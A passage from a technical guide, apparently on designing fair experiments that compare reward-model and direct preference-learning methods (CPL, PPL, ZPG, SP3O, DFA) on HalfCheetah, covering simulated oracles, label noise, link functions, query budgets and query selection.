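| Sign-SZPO | Trajectories from two policies, or batches of them | Same start, no chance, known link function | The policy with the higher average return wins most votes |
| SP3O | Segments | Same start, no chance, whole trajectories | A known link function, and an oracle that can judge what would follow the segment |
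| Dual Feedback Actor (DFA) | Two actions in one state, or trajectories | Reference policy; with action pairs, also no chance | For its guarantee, an oracle that knows each action's long-run value |

### CPL and PPL

CPL changes the assumption about the oracle. DPO has to turn advantages into returns, and the start-state and luck terms come from that conversion. If the oracle already judges a segment by the sum of its advantages, no conversion is needed. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use an objective that rewards randomness in the policy instead of closeness to a reference. The advantage is then α · log π\*(a|s), where α sets the weight of randomness, and the loss is

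loss = −log σ(α · Σ γᵗ · [log π(a⁺|s⁺) − log π(a⁻|s⁻)])

The plus sign marks the preferred segment and the minus sign the rejected one. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

The negative of the advantage is the regret, or what the agent loses by not acting optimally, so this is called a regret model of preference. Hejna and colleagues motivate it with a task that gives reward only at a goal. Two segments that both miss the goal have the same return, but one may move towards it and the other away. Whether people judge by regret is a question about the oracle. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited answers by an oracle that judges by regret. With fewer answers, it still learns a policy that is optimal for some reward function, though not necessarily the right one.

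When CPL uses a reference policy and γ = 1, its loss is DPO's loss applied to segments. The two methods can then share code, and they differ only in what they assume the labels mean. This difference matters when a program answers the queries, because a program that adds up the hidden reward over each segment breaks CPL's assumption.

For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation, the log-probability of a torque falls with its squared distance from the policy's mean. CPL therefore brings the policy's means closer to the preferred torques than to the rejected ones. Many policies can achieve the same loss, including some that favour torques absent from the data. To counter this, CPL multiplies the rejected segment's term by a number λ below 1, so the update puts more weight on raising the log-probability of preferred behaviour than on lowering that of rejected behaviour.

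CPL scores every segment as if the best policy had produced it, which is plainly false early in an online run. Suppose the cheetah makes a good leap, but its clumsy early policy can't land it, and the oracle rejects the segment. CPL makes the leap less likely, although a better policy would have profited from it. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, call this likelihood mismatch. In PPL, each step's score depends on the policy μ that was acting:

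score = α · [log π\*(a|s) − D(s, a)]

D is the expected discounted sum of KL divergences between μ and the best policy, π\*, over the steps that follow. Training uses the learner's current policy in place of π\*, and the loss applies the logistic function to the difference between the two segments' summed scores. In the leap example, D can account for part of the rejection, so the leap loses less probability.

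Labelling the policies takes almost no extra work in an online experiment, because the program can save the Gaussian's means and standard deviations with each step. D is harder to estimate because it depends on states that μ would visit later, but the remaining steps of the stored segment can give a rough estimate.

### ZPG and Sign-SZPO

Zhang and Ying's ZPG avoids log-ratios by comparing two policies instead of two sets of actions (*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, 2024). "Zeroth-order" means the method estimates a gradient from the results of small changes, without differentiation.

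ZPG draws a random direction v with one number for each parameter in the policy network, and moves the parameters θ a distance μ along it. It runs the old and the shifted policy for an episode each and asks the oracle which trajectory is better. If a fraction p of the votes favours the shifted policy, the inverse of the link function gives an estimated return difference:

estimated difference = log[p / (1 − p)] / c

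The update then moves θ along v in proportion to this difference divided by μ. With c = 0.003, the value Zhang and Ying used for HalfCheetah, 70 votes out of 101 imply a difference of about 270. Unanimous votes give an infinite difference, so the program has to cap it. A single binary answer is always unanimous, which is why ZPG normally needs several answers per query.

Start states and luck still affect individual comparisons, but they favour the old policy as often as the new one and mostly average out over many rounds. The main inefficiency comes from the number of parameters, which was about 6,000 for the policy networks in Zhang and Ying's robot experiments. A random direction in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.013, so most of each step does nothing useful. Each pair of episodes is also used for only one update.

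Sign-SZPO keeps only the sign of the estimated difference, which it gets from a majority vote, so the learner doesn't need to know the link function. That function still has to be smooth, increasing and symmetric, with equal returns giving a probability of one half. Suppose the oracle's preference probability rises linearly by 0.0005 per unit of return. The same 70 votes now imply a true difference of about 386, so ZPG's estimate of 270 is wrong but has the right sign.

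The distance μ needs tuning for both methods. If it is too large, the comparison reflects a distant policy rather than the local gradient. If it is too small, the two policies behave almost identically and the oracle's preference is close to random. Zhang and Ying used 0.3 for HalfCheetah and 0.03 for Hopper, with a learning rate about a tenth of μ. They also passed the estimated directions to the AdamW optimiser, which reduces noise by combining directions from several rounds.

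A majority vote can still pick the policy with the lower average return. Suppose the shifted policy gains 50 in nine episodes out of ten but falls and loses 1,000 in the tenth. Its average return drops by 55, yet a consistent oracle prefers it about 90 per cent of the time. The theory solves this by having the oracle compare the average returns of two large batches of trajectories. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be poor at such judgements, and their experiments compared single trajectories, which was a reasonable simplification for HalfCheetah because it has little randomness.

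### SP3O

SP3O uses gradients like DPO and return differences like ZPG. In each round Assmus and colleagues run a frozen reference policy for 10 trajectories, cut these into segments and pair the segments at random. The inverse link function turns the oracle's vote share on each pair into an estimated difference D. The policy then takes several gradient steps to increase the average of

D · w(A) · w(B)

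Each step of A has a ratio, the current policy's probability for the action divided by the reference's, and w(A) is the product of these ratios. w(B) is calculated the same way over the steps of B, but with the previous update's policy instead of the current one, so the gradient runs only through A. The program uses each pair again with A and B swapped and the sign of D reversed, which requires no extra queries. Like PPO, SP3O limits the effect of each step's ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, which keeps the policy from moving too far on one batch. After these steps, the program sets the reference to the current policy.

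At the start of a round every ratio is 1, and the update is an ordinary policy gradient. It raises the probability of A's actions if A did better than B and lowers it if A did worse. A lucky start or a random shove changes D independently of which action the policy sampled, so its effect on the gradient averages out to zero. Such effects don't average out this way in DPO, because it fits the log-ratios to the oracle's answer for each pair.

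The method needs an oracle that scores a segment by adding the discounted reward inside it to the Q-value of its last step, which is what the current policy would go on to earn from there. The Q-value accounts for the end-state value that plain segment returns leave out. In their simulations, Assmus and colleagues computed the Q-value from the actual rewards in the rest of the rollout, so the oracle used information from outside the segment that an oracle for a reward model normally does not get.

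The look-ahead also affects the best segment length. If the oracle misjudges the future by up to ν, a segment of L steps carries an error of up to γᴸ⁻¹ · ν. At γ = 0.99, that is 0.83ν for 20 steps and 0.61ν for 50. Longer segments reduce this error, but the same viewing budget covers fewer of them, so the sampling error grows with the square root of L. It rises by almost 60 per cent from 20 to 50 steps. The best length should therefore increase with the budget, as it did in the HalfCheetah test.

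SP3O has the same problem with unanimous votes as ZPG. In the language-model experiment, Assmus and colleagues avoided it by setting D to +1 or −1. An experimenter with only one binary answer per query can do the same, but this treats narrow and clear wins alike. Assmus and colleagues also acknowledge that methods without a reward model need many queries throughout training.

### DFA

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, start with the smallest possible comparison. The oracle sees one state and two actions and picks the better action. The loss is

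loss = −log σ(α · [log π(a⁺|s) − log π(a⁻|s)])

Both actions are taken in the same state, so V(s) cancels. If the oracle compares actions by Q, which already averages over possible next states, random transitions don't affect its preference either. Khorasani and colleagues prove, for problems small enough to list every state and action, that minimising this loss gives the same policy as SAC's objective if the oracle follows the Bradley-Terry model on the optimal Q-values. DFA has no reference policy and can reuse old comparisons.

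Such an oracle is hard to find. A person shown a cheetah in mid-stride and two sets of six torques cannot tell which is better in the long run. DFA can instead compare whole trajectories, replacing the single log-probability with a sum of log-probabilities. If the oracle judges trajectories by return, the start-state and luck terms reappear.

DFA can also generate its own preferences. It takes a state from the replay buffer, finds the most similar other state in the buffer, and uses a learned Q-function to compare which of the actions taken in the two states would be better in the first. Because the Q-function is trained on numerical rewards, this version is unsuitable for a comparison where the reward is hidden. Training the Q-function on a reward model instead would keep the true reward hidden, but DFA would then no longer be a direct method.

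If the oracle is a program that compares whole HalfCheetah trajectories by return, the basic direct method to run is Online DPO with matched starts and an updated reference. Sign-SZPO is a useful second method because it does not depend on log-ratios and works with single binary answers. For segment queries, SP3O is the better candidate if the oracle can supply the look-ahead, while CPL fits only if the oracle bases its answers on advantage.

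## Set up the preference oracle

At the same expertise factor, an oracle is much less consistent on short segments than on whole trajectories. Suppose a reward model learns from pairs of 50-step HalfCheetah segments and Online DPO from pairs of 1,000-step trajectories, and in every pair one gait earns 0.1 more per step than the other. With a factor of 0.01, the oracle picks the better trajectory 73 per cent of the time but the better segment only 51 per cent of the time, so the reward model trains on nearly random labels. With a factor of 0.2, it picks the better segment 73 per cent of the time and the better trajectory almost always. Changing the factor could therefore reverse the result of the comparison.

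### B-Pref's six oracles

The usual imperfect oracles come from B-Pref, in which Lee and colleagues define six "simulated teachers" that have access to the hidden reward. One is perfect, and each of the others has a single flaw. Below, R is the return of a segment, r_t is the reward at step t, L is the segment's length and c is the expertise factor.

| Oracle | Rule |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks A if R(A) > R(B), otherwise B |
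| Stochastic | Picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−c · [R(A) − R(B)])), with c = 1 |
| Mistaken | Makes the perfect choice, then reverses it with probability 0.1 |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if R(A) and R(B) are both below a threshold δ |
| Indifferent | Declares a tie if R(A) and R(B) differ by less than δ |
| Short-sighted | Picks the segment with the larger Σ 0.9^(L−t) · r_t |

The threshold δ is 10 per cent of the current policy's average return over the length of a segment. If the policy averages 2,000 per 1,000-step episode, a 50-step segment averages 100 and δ is 10. This rule fails early in training on HalfCheetah, where a flailing robot can have a negative return. If the policy averages −200 per episode, a segment averages −10 and δ is −1. The indifferent oracle then never declares a tie, and the skipping oracle discards most pairs because a typical segment's return is below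 δ. It is better to base the tie threshold on the spread of recent segment returns and to use the skipping oracle only on tasks without negative rewards.

The short-sighted oracle treats the two sides very differently. In a 50-step segment, the last 10 steps carry about 65 per cent of the weight. In a 1,000-step trajectory, the last 44 steps carry 99 per cent, so the oracle's preference depends almost entirely on the final two seconds of a 50-second episode.

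Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO with each oracle on B-Pref's four tasks, with ten runs per task. Both methods learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and indifferent oracles, but often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic oracles, which give wrong answers. Label smoothing, which trains the reward model towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, hardly helped.

On Quadruped-walk, an oracle that skipped queries or declared ties was more useful than the perfect one. This is probably because the perfect oracle has to pick a winner between nearly equal segments, and the loss then pushes their predicted returns apart. Direct methods may gain less from ties. For DPO, a tie only pushes the two log-ratio sums together. For ZPG, it gives an estimated difference of zero, so there is no update. Lee and colleagues tested no direct methods, so their results don't show whether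 wrong labels harm direct methods more than reward-model methods.

The way a learner selects its queries also affects how many wrong answers it gets. In the Quadruped-walk tests, choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed produced more ties than choosing at random, but also higher returns. Such pairs tend to be close, and a stochastic oracle makes most of its errors on close pairs. A reward-model method that selects them will therefore get more wrong answers than a direct method that pairs its trajectories at random, even if the oracle's expertise factor is the same for both.

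### Choosing the expertise factor

B-Pref sets c to 1 for all tasks and segment lengths. Assmus and colleagues instead set c to 10/H for the methods that compare whole trajectories, where H is the episode length. If one trajectory earns 0.1 more reward per step than another, the oracle prefers it with probability 0.73 both at H = 1,000 (c = 0.01, return difference 100) and at H = 100 (c = 0.1, return difference 10). If c stayed at 0.01, the probability at H = 100 would be only 0.52. Longer episodes might then seem to help a method when they had only made the oracle more consistent.

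An experimenter who takes a majority vote needs roughly 100 times as many votes at 0.52 as at 0.73 to identify the better trajectory with the same confidence. The convergence bound that Zhang and Ying prove for Sign-SZPO scales the same way. If the expertise factor falls to a tenth of its value, the method needs 100 times as many comparisons per round to keep the bound's voting-error term unchanged.

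For SP3O, Assmus and colleagues used a factor of 0.1 on HalfCheetah. Their oracle multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step into the future, so a gap of 0.1 per step adds up to about 10, and the probability is again 0.73. This match only holds if the episode continues for long enough after both segments, because the oracle counts the same number of later steps for each, limited by the segment nearer the end of its episode. If one of two 20-step segments is the last in its episode, the oracle counts no later steps for either, and the same gap gives a probability of only about 0.55.

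By the same logic, a segment of L steps needs a factor of 10/L, or 0.2 for 50 steps. This is only a starting point, because two short segments usually differ more per step than two whole trajectories, in which good and bad moments average out. It is better to collect a common pool of behaviour before the experiment and cut it into the units that each side will compare. The experimenter can then adjust c separately for each side until the oracle picks the option with the higher return equally often for both, say on 80 per cent of pairs.

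Setting the oracle to be equally accurate for both sides assumes that the judge finds their queries equally easy. Assmus and colleagues argue that people often find short segments easier to evaluate than long trajectories. If so, equal accuracy favours the side that queries on trajectories. The experimenter should at least report how often the oracle was right on each side's queries.

### When the learner assumes the wrong link function

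In a link-function mismatch, the oracle's preference probabilities follow a different curve from the one the learner assumes. If only the expertise factor is wrong, the harm is usually small. SP3O rescales its estimated return differences to a standard deviation of 1, which cancels the error. In DPO, a wrong factor has the same effect as a different β. A reward model can compensate by adjusting the scale of its outputs.

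A preference curve of the wrong shape causes more trouble. Suppose three gaits have returns of 2,000, 1,600 and 1,200, and the oracle's preference probability rises linearly, by 0.0005 per unit of difference in return. The oracle prefers each gait to the next best with probability 0.7, and the best to the worst with probability 0.9. A learner that assumes a logistic link converts 0.7 into a score difference of 0.85 and 0.9 into one of 2.20. But the two smaller differences add up to only 1.70, so no set of scores fits all three probabilities, and both reward models and DPO can only approximate them. The approximation can keep the gaits in the right order and still distort the gaps between them, which matters when a policy has to weigh frequent small gains against a rare large loss.

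The mistaken oracle also causes a mismatch, because its preference probability never exceeds 0.9. With an assumed factor of 0.01, the inverse logistic function converts a 90 per cent vote share into a return difference of 220, whether the true difference is 20 or 2,000. This should affect ZPG and SP3O most, since both use the estimated size of the difference in their updates.

A mismatched link should affect Sign-SZPO least because the method uses only the winner of the vote, and Zhang and Ying report that it was robust to such mismatches in their experiments. The perfect oracle breaks the smoothness condition in their guarantee, since its preference probability jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as one return exceeds the other. It also gives only unanimous votes, which suit Sign-SZPO better than ZPG or SP3O, so a test with perfect labels is not neutral between methods.

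### What the judge scores

B-Pref's oracles score a segment by the reward inside it, which researchers call its partial return. The two main alternatives are regret, which CPL assumes, and reward plus expected future reward, which SP3O assumes. The formulas are:

- partial return = Σ r_t
- regret = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)], where lower is better
- future value = Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · r_t over all steps but the last, plus γᴸ⁻¹ · Q^π(s_L, a_L)

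V\* and Q\* are the values under the best possible policy, and Q^π is the value under the policy that produced the segment. The invented example below shows how the three scores can disagree. Its segments all start from the same state, and there is no discounting.

| Segment | Reward inside it | Plus what the best policy would earn next | Plus what the current policy would earn next |
|---|---|---|---|
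| Lunge that ends on the cheetah's back | 60 | 2,060 | 360 |
| Fast leap with an unsteady landing | 55 | 2,655 | 555 |
| Steady run | 50 | 2,450 | 1,550 |

An oracle that ranks by partial return prefers the lunge. One that ranks by regret prefers the leap, because a better policy could recover from the landing and keep the speed. One that ranks by future value prefers the steady run, because the current policy usually falls after a leap.

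Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the regret model described human preferences better than the partial return model and led to better learned reward functions. They left tests with deep learning to later work, so the result may not carry over to robot control.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example of two segments that both have a partial return of −2 but differ in regret. A partial-return oracle would choose between them at random, whereas most people would probably choose the one with less regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that a model based on the change in expected return also fits the human data better than partial return does.

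These findings suggest that people consider where a segment leads, but they don't establish whether people imagine the best policy continuing from there or the policy they are watching. Assmus and colleagues argue for the latter, because a rater may have no idea what the best policy would do. This is plausible, but their experiments used simulated oracles rather than human raters.

When the oracle compares whole trajectories, the choice between the three scores hardly matters. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* notes that regret and partial return give the same preferences if transitions are deterministic, both segments start in the same state, and each ends in a terminal state. HalfCheetah trajectories with the same start state meet these conditions if reaching the time limit counts as a terminal state. Future value also reduces to the return, apart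 from discounting, because no reward follows the last step.

With segments, the choice between regret and partial return does matter, because a partial-return oracle disadvantages CPL more than a regret oracle disadvantages a reward model. When the labels follow regret, a reward model learns something close to the best policy's advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for every other action. Maximising its sum still leads to the best policy on HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length. When the labels follow partial return, CPL treats immediate reward as if it were advantage, so it learns to favour actions with high immediate reward, such as lunging forward.

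### Information outside the segment

SP3O's simulated oracle uses the rest of the rollout to score a segment, so it does not have to forecast anything. For a 20-step segment early in a long episode with steady reward, about 82 per cent of the score comes from steps after the segment. The share is 95 per cent for 5-step segments and about 60 per cent for 50-step segments. Assmus and colleagues matched the number of steps that each method submitted to the oracle, but this does not account for the later steps that contributed to SP3O's labels.

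A person could sometimes supply this information. At a discount of 0.99, the next 100 steps matter most, which is about five seconds on HalfCheetah. A rater can see that a cheetah tipping backwards will soon be on its back. Someone who has watched several full episodes of the current policy may also know which gaits usually end in a fall. Forecasting is much harder just after the policy has changed, or when a gripper is approaching an object it might not grasp. Showing the rater the next five seconds would solve this, but the query would then cover 120 steps, and the reward model should be able to use them too.

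For a fair test, the experimenter can run both methods twice, once with a partial-return oracle and once with a future-value oracle. A reward-model learner could use the future-value labels by adding its critic's Q-value for the last step to the segment's predicted reward, although this design would need testing first. If SP3O wins only with the future-value oracle, its advantage depends on a judge who can forecast the policy's behaviour.

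### Errors that follow a pattern

The mistaken oracle is equally likely to be wrong on easy and hard pairs. If it draws a new error for every vote, the majority of 51 votes is practically never wrong at a 10 per cent error rate, while a reward model that gets one binary answer per query has 10 per cent of its labels reversed. But people often get a pair wrong for a shared reason, such as a detail that is hard to see, so asking more of them doesn't help.

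Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested errors that depend on the pair. Their main learner was RIME, the successor to PEBBLE that filters out suspicious answers. On Cheetah-run, they compared uniform errors with errors on pairs whose states and actions were similar, errors on pairs to which the reward model gave similar returns, and a mixture of these two patterns. The average returns over five runs were:

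| Share of wrong answers | Uniform | Similar behaviour | Similar predicted return | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 | 562 |
| 20% | 555 | 568 | 455 | 508 |
| 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 | 295 |
| 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 | 0 |

At an error rate of 30 per cent, the return was 473 or 182, depending only on which answers were wrong. RIME looks for answers that contradict the reward model's predictions, and an error on a pair with similar predicted returns barely contradicts them. However, the runs varied a lot, and on Walker-walk, errors on such pairs did less harm than uniform errors at rates up to 30 per cent. Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which don't filter answers. At least one of these three usually did better than RIME on Cheetah-run.

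The tests covered only reward-model methods. The most damaging error pattern on Cheetah-run would not work in a comparison with direct methods, because it depends on the predictions of the learner's own reward model, which a direct method doesn't have. Errors based on the similarity of the behaviour itself can apply to both kinds of method.

### Vision-language models and people as judges

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, also make errors that follow a pattern. Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to label images from CartPole, a simple balancing task, and a robot-arm soccer task. On CartPole, the smallest model mislabelled 46 per cent of pairs, mostly when the images looked alike. The agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was uniform. With the middle-sized model, the agent did better with uniform errors (−22)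 than with the model's own (−158), though Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once. On the soccer task, the three models mislabelled 30 to 46 per cent of pairs, and no agent solved the task.

Stronger models are still unreliable judges on some tasks. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained reward models on GPT-5.6 Luna's comparisons of still images. With ordinary pairwise labels, a robot arm succeeded 89 per cent of the time at opening a drawer, 39 per cent at closing a door and 38 per cent at pressing a button. The paper's Oracle baseline reached 86, 100 and 88 per cent. These are averages over five runs, with wide margins of error.

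Katkuri and colleagues also had to try several camera settings and make the robot transparent so it didn't block the view. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy on a reaching task. For HalfCheetah, a vision-language model would also need video or a sequence of frames, because a still image does not show speed.

Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were at least half as efficient as a program's, which is still the best evidence about people as judges in control tasks. This supports using simulated oracles to develop methods, but it does not show whether a reward model and a direct method would rank in the same order with human labels as with a program's.

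### Which oracles to run

For HalfCheetah, the main test should use a stochastic oracle with the expertise factor calibrated separately for segments and trajectories. This oracle fits the assumption most methods on both sides make, and its labels contain some noise. DPO and Sign-SZPO should compare whole trajectories with matched starts, which avoids the dispute about what the judge scores. The reward model can use partial returns on segments.

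Three more oracles are worth running:

- **A perfect oracle.** If a reward model or DPO fails even here, wrong labels are not the cause.
- **A mistaken oracle with a 10 per cent error rate.** It should decide once per pair whether to be wrong and repeat that answer in every vote, so that methods with many votes per query can't average the error away.
- **An oracle that errs mostly on similar behaviour, again at 10 per cent overall.** Comparing it with the mistaken oracle shows whether the pattern of errors changes the ranking of the methods.

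If the experiment includes SP3O, it also needs the pair of tests with and without look-ahead. CPL needs a regret oracle, which the experimenter can approximate with the value functions of an agent trained on the true reward.

An experimenter who can't run a whole experiment with human raters can still ask people to label a few hundred pairs. The pairs should come from both methods and from early and late in training. Comparing the labels with the hidden reward gives a realistic error rate and shows which pairs people get wrong, and the experimenter can then adjust the simulated oracles to match. If the winning method changes from one oracle to another, the experimenter should report the results for each oracle separately, because an average would depend on which oracles were included.

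## Give both sides the same budget, access and start

Even when two learners share a well-calibrated oracle, one may get much more help from it because it makes more queries, makes them at better times, or starts from a policy that already performs fairly well.

### Six resources that conflict

An experimenter can try to match the two sides on any of these:

- queries
- binary answers
- timesteps the oracle must view, counting both behaviours in each pair
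- environment steps, including any spent on pre-training
- computation
- prior data, such as demonstrations or logged behaviour

Simple arithmetic ties the first three together:

viewed timesteps = 2 · length of each behaviour · queries

binary answers = votes per query · queries

If a reward model learns from 50-step segments and Online DPO learns from 1,000-step trajectories, giving both the same number of queries means DPO's oracle views 20 times as many steps. Matching the number of steps viewed instead gives the reward model 20 times as many queries. If the number of votes per query also differs, the two methods receive different numbers of answers from the same number of queries.

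Matching the number of queries can also leave the number of environment steps unequal. On HalfCheetah, 2,000 queries about separate pairs of fresh trajectories take 4 million steps, while 2,000 separate pairs of 50-step segments for training a reward model can come from only 200,000 steps. Matching environment steps can in turn leave computation unequal. SAC usually updates its networks after every environment step, so a million steps mean about a million updates. Assmus and colleagues also gave Online DPO a million steps, but it made only five passes over each of 100 batches.

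Using each side's usual settings would not give them equal budgets, because those settings are very different. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave their reward-model learners 100 queries on Cheetah-run, each comparing two 50-step segments and returning one binary answer. Their oracle therefore viewed 10,000 timesteps over the whole run. In the SP3O experiments, Online DPO's oracle viewed nine times as many in a single policy update. Part of the gap arises because Hu and colleagues' oracle made no errors, so one vote per pair was enough.

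### SP3O's budget at 1,000 steps

The SP3O experiments show how matching budgets in one unit affects the other units. In each update, Online DPO used 10 trajectories of 1,000 steps, which gave 45 pairs. With 50 votes per pair, this required 2,250 binary answers. Each pair contains 2,000 timesteps, so the oracle viewed 90,000 timesteps.

Assmus and colleagues gave SP3O as many segment pairs as fit into the same 90,000 timesteps. A pair of 20-step segments contains 40 timesteps, so SP3O got 2,250 pairs. Each pair received 50 votes, for a total of 112,500 binary answers per update. Over the 100 updates of a run, Online DPO received 225,000 answers and SP3O received 11.25 million. With 5-step segments, SP3O's total rises to 45 million.

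ZPG also ran 10 trajectories per update, but half of them came from the shifted policy, which left 25 pairs. It therefore used as many environment steps as the other methods, but made fewer queries, received fewer answers and required less viewing than Online DPO.

The stated purpose of matching timesteps was to keep SP3O from giving the oracle more information than Online DPO did. Apart from the look-ahead, matching timesteps achieves that. But it does not limit the information the oracle returns, and SP3O's learner received 50 times as many answers as Online DPO's.

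Even "viewed timesteps" needs a definition, because each trajectory appears in nine pairs and a rater may watch it more than once. The 10 trajectories contain 10,000 distinct timesteps, or 500 seconds of simulated footage. A rater who could rank all ten after seeing each one once could answer all 45 queries from that footage. A rater who rewatches both trajectories for every pair needs 4,500 seconds, and 50 such raters need 50 times that in total.

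### Which unit to count

Reward-model papers usually measure the budget in queries, which makes sense when the labeller's effort goes into deciding which behaviour is better. Counting queries favours whichever side asks about longer behaviour, because a query about a 50-second episode counts the same as one about a one-second clip.

Binary answers are the right unit for the budget when each vote costs money, as when an experimenter pays a new rater or calls a vision-language model again. Each answer also carries at most one bit of information, so the number of answers limits how much the learner receives. Under this budget, each side can choose between repeating votes on one pair and asking about new pairs. Fifty votes on one pair are largely redundant, whereas a reward model can be trained on 50 answers about 50 different pairs. If ZPG needs repeated votes to estimate a return difference,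 each vote should count against its budget.

Measuring the budget in viewed timesteps makes sense when a person has to watch every clip in real time. Assmus and colleagues add that many short comparisons give more information than a few long ones of the same total length. This favours segments, provided that short comparisons take little effort.

They are not quite that cheap, because a rater also needs time to decide. Suppose a decision takes 3 seconds and the rater watches the two behaviours one after the other. A pair of 20-step segments then takes 5 seconds and a pair of whole trajectories takes 103. The time for 45 trajectory pairs is enough for 927 segment pairs, which is well below 2,250. The budgets per update, at 50 votes per query, are:

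| What the experimenter matches | Online DPO's queries | SP3O's queries | SP3O's binary answers | Timesteps in SP3O's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 45 | 45 | 2,250 | 1,800 |
| Rater time | 45 | 927 | 46,350 | 37,080 |
| Viewed timesteps | 45 | 2,250 | 112,500 | 90,000 |

Matching queries means assuming that viewing takes no time, and matching timesteps means assuming that deciding takes none. Real raters spend time on both. An experimenter who doesn't know the decision time can run both extremes. If the side that uses segments wins even with equal queries, or loses even with equal timesteps, that result holds for any decision time, as long as extra labels never hurt.

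Environment steps matter most on a physical robot, where each one takes time and causes wear. Simulated steps are quick and cause no wear, but both sides should still have the same limit on them, because extra practice can substitute for labels. Computation is usually the least expensive resource and the hardest to match, so reporting it is enough. Both sides should have all the prior data, since a learner may gain more from one demonstration of running than from many comparisons.

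For HalfCheetah with a simulated oracle in place of human raters, rater time is the best main budget, and both methods should have the same limit on environment steps. The experimenter should also report the number of queries, answers and viewed timesteps, so that readers who weight these differently can recalculate the totals.

### When each side may ask

Once the query budget runs out, a reward-model learner can keep training on its last reward model, but online DPO more or less stops because it has no new labels to train on. A schedule that spends all the queries in the first fifth of the run therefore handicaps DPO.

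Reward-model learning also suffers when queries end early. On Cheetah-run, Hu and colleagues made 10 queries every 20,000 steps, which used up 100 queries in about 200,000 steps. On some four-legged tasks, their method QPA at first learned faster than SAC with the true reward, then stalled once the queries ended. When they used more queries and spread them over the whole run, QPA often learned faster than SAC, and on Quadruped-run it also scored higher. That test changed both the number of queries and their timing, so it doesn't show how much the timing contributed.

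It is fairer to let each side spread the same total number of labels over the run as it likes. If the raters are human, the number of separate sessions also needs a limit, because someone has to be available for each one. An Online DPO run that collects labels at each of 100 updates needs 100 sessions, while Hu and colleagues' schedule on Cheetah-run needs 10. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), a paper on language models, warns that frequent calls on a judge can raise annotation and computing costs. It instead generates a batch of pairs from the current policy before training starts or resumes.

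Access also includes permission to reuse old labels. The name "Online DPO" covers two practices. Assmus and colleagues train on each batch and then move on to a new one. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that adds each new pair to a growing dataset and refits the policy to all of it, keeping the original reference policy throughout. Reuse is legitimate because DPO does not depend on how the samples were generated (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025).

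Both sides should be free to keep every label. If a method can't use old labels, that is a disadvantage of the method, and the experimenter shouldn't hide it by discarding the reward model's old labels too. Both sides should also be free to get more training examples from each label. For example, QPA cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each queried pair of segments and gives them all the original label, which adds computation but no queries.

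### Who chooses the pairs

A learner with thousands of stored segments can ask the oracle about only a few of them. The standard way to choose queries in reward-model methods is ensemble-disagreement sampling. The program draws many candidate pairs at random from the replay buffer, and three reward networks each predict the probability that the oracle will prefer the first segment in each pair. The program then queries the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

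Suppose the three networks predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for one pair, and 0.5 each for another. Both pairs have an average prediction of 0.5, but the variance is 0.11 for the first and zero for the second. All three networks give the second pair even odds, so its label would mostly be noise. A label for the first pair will show that at least one network is wrong.

The weakness is that a pair can be informative about the reward but useless to the policy, which Hu and colleagues call query-policy misalignment. In their demonstration, an agent starts at the point (1, 1) on a plane and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible. It can move up to one unit along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine steps. The learner, PEBBLE, had only eight queries comparing 5-step segments, and the oracle preferred the segment with the smaller total distance to the goal.

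Hu and colleagues compared three rules for selecting queries: random choice, ensemble disagreement, and random choice restricted to recent behaviour. The first query was random in every case. After that, the two rules that searched all the stored behaviour often picked segments from places the current policy no longer visited. Labels for those segments improved the reward model in regions that didn't affect the agent's next attempt. The agent learned markedly better with queries about recent behaviour, although the paper reports this only as learning curves.

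The full QPA method applies the same idea to larger tasks. These are average returns over five runs, with PEBBLE using ensemble disagreement:

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 60 | 301 | 529 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 653 |
| Cheetah-run | 140 | 499 | 648 |
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 | 672 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 803 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 | 862 |

On Cheetah-run, QPA did about as well with 60 queries as PEBBLE did with 140. QPA also trains the critic more often on recent data and cuts up the queried segments, so the gain can't be credited to its selection rule alone. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 60 to 200.

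A cleaner test changed only the selection rule in PEBBLE. On Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run, the segments that ordinary PEBBLE queried were unlikely under the current policy. Restricting the choice to recent trajectories made the queried segments much more likely under that policy and raised returns considerably. Drawing even 20 or 50 per cent of QPA's queries from the whole buffer lowered its returns. However, a very small pool of recent trajectories may contain only near-identical segments. Hu and colleagues kept the last 10 trajectories on most tasks.

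Online DPO always queries preferences about its current policy's behaviour. If the reward-model side uses PEBBLE with its usual rule for choosing queries, it gets stale queries while DPO gets relevant ones. DPO could then win solely because of the choice of pairs.

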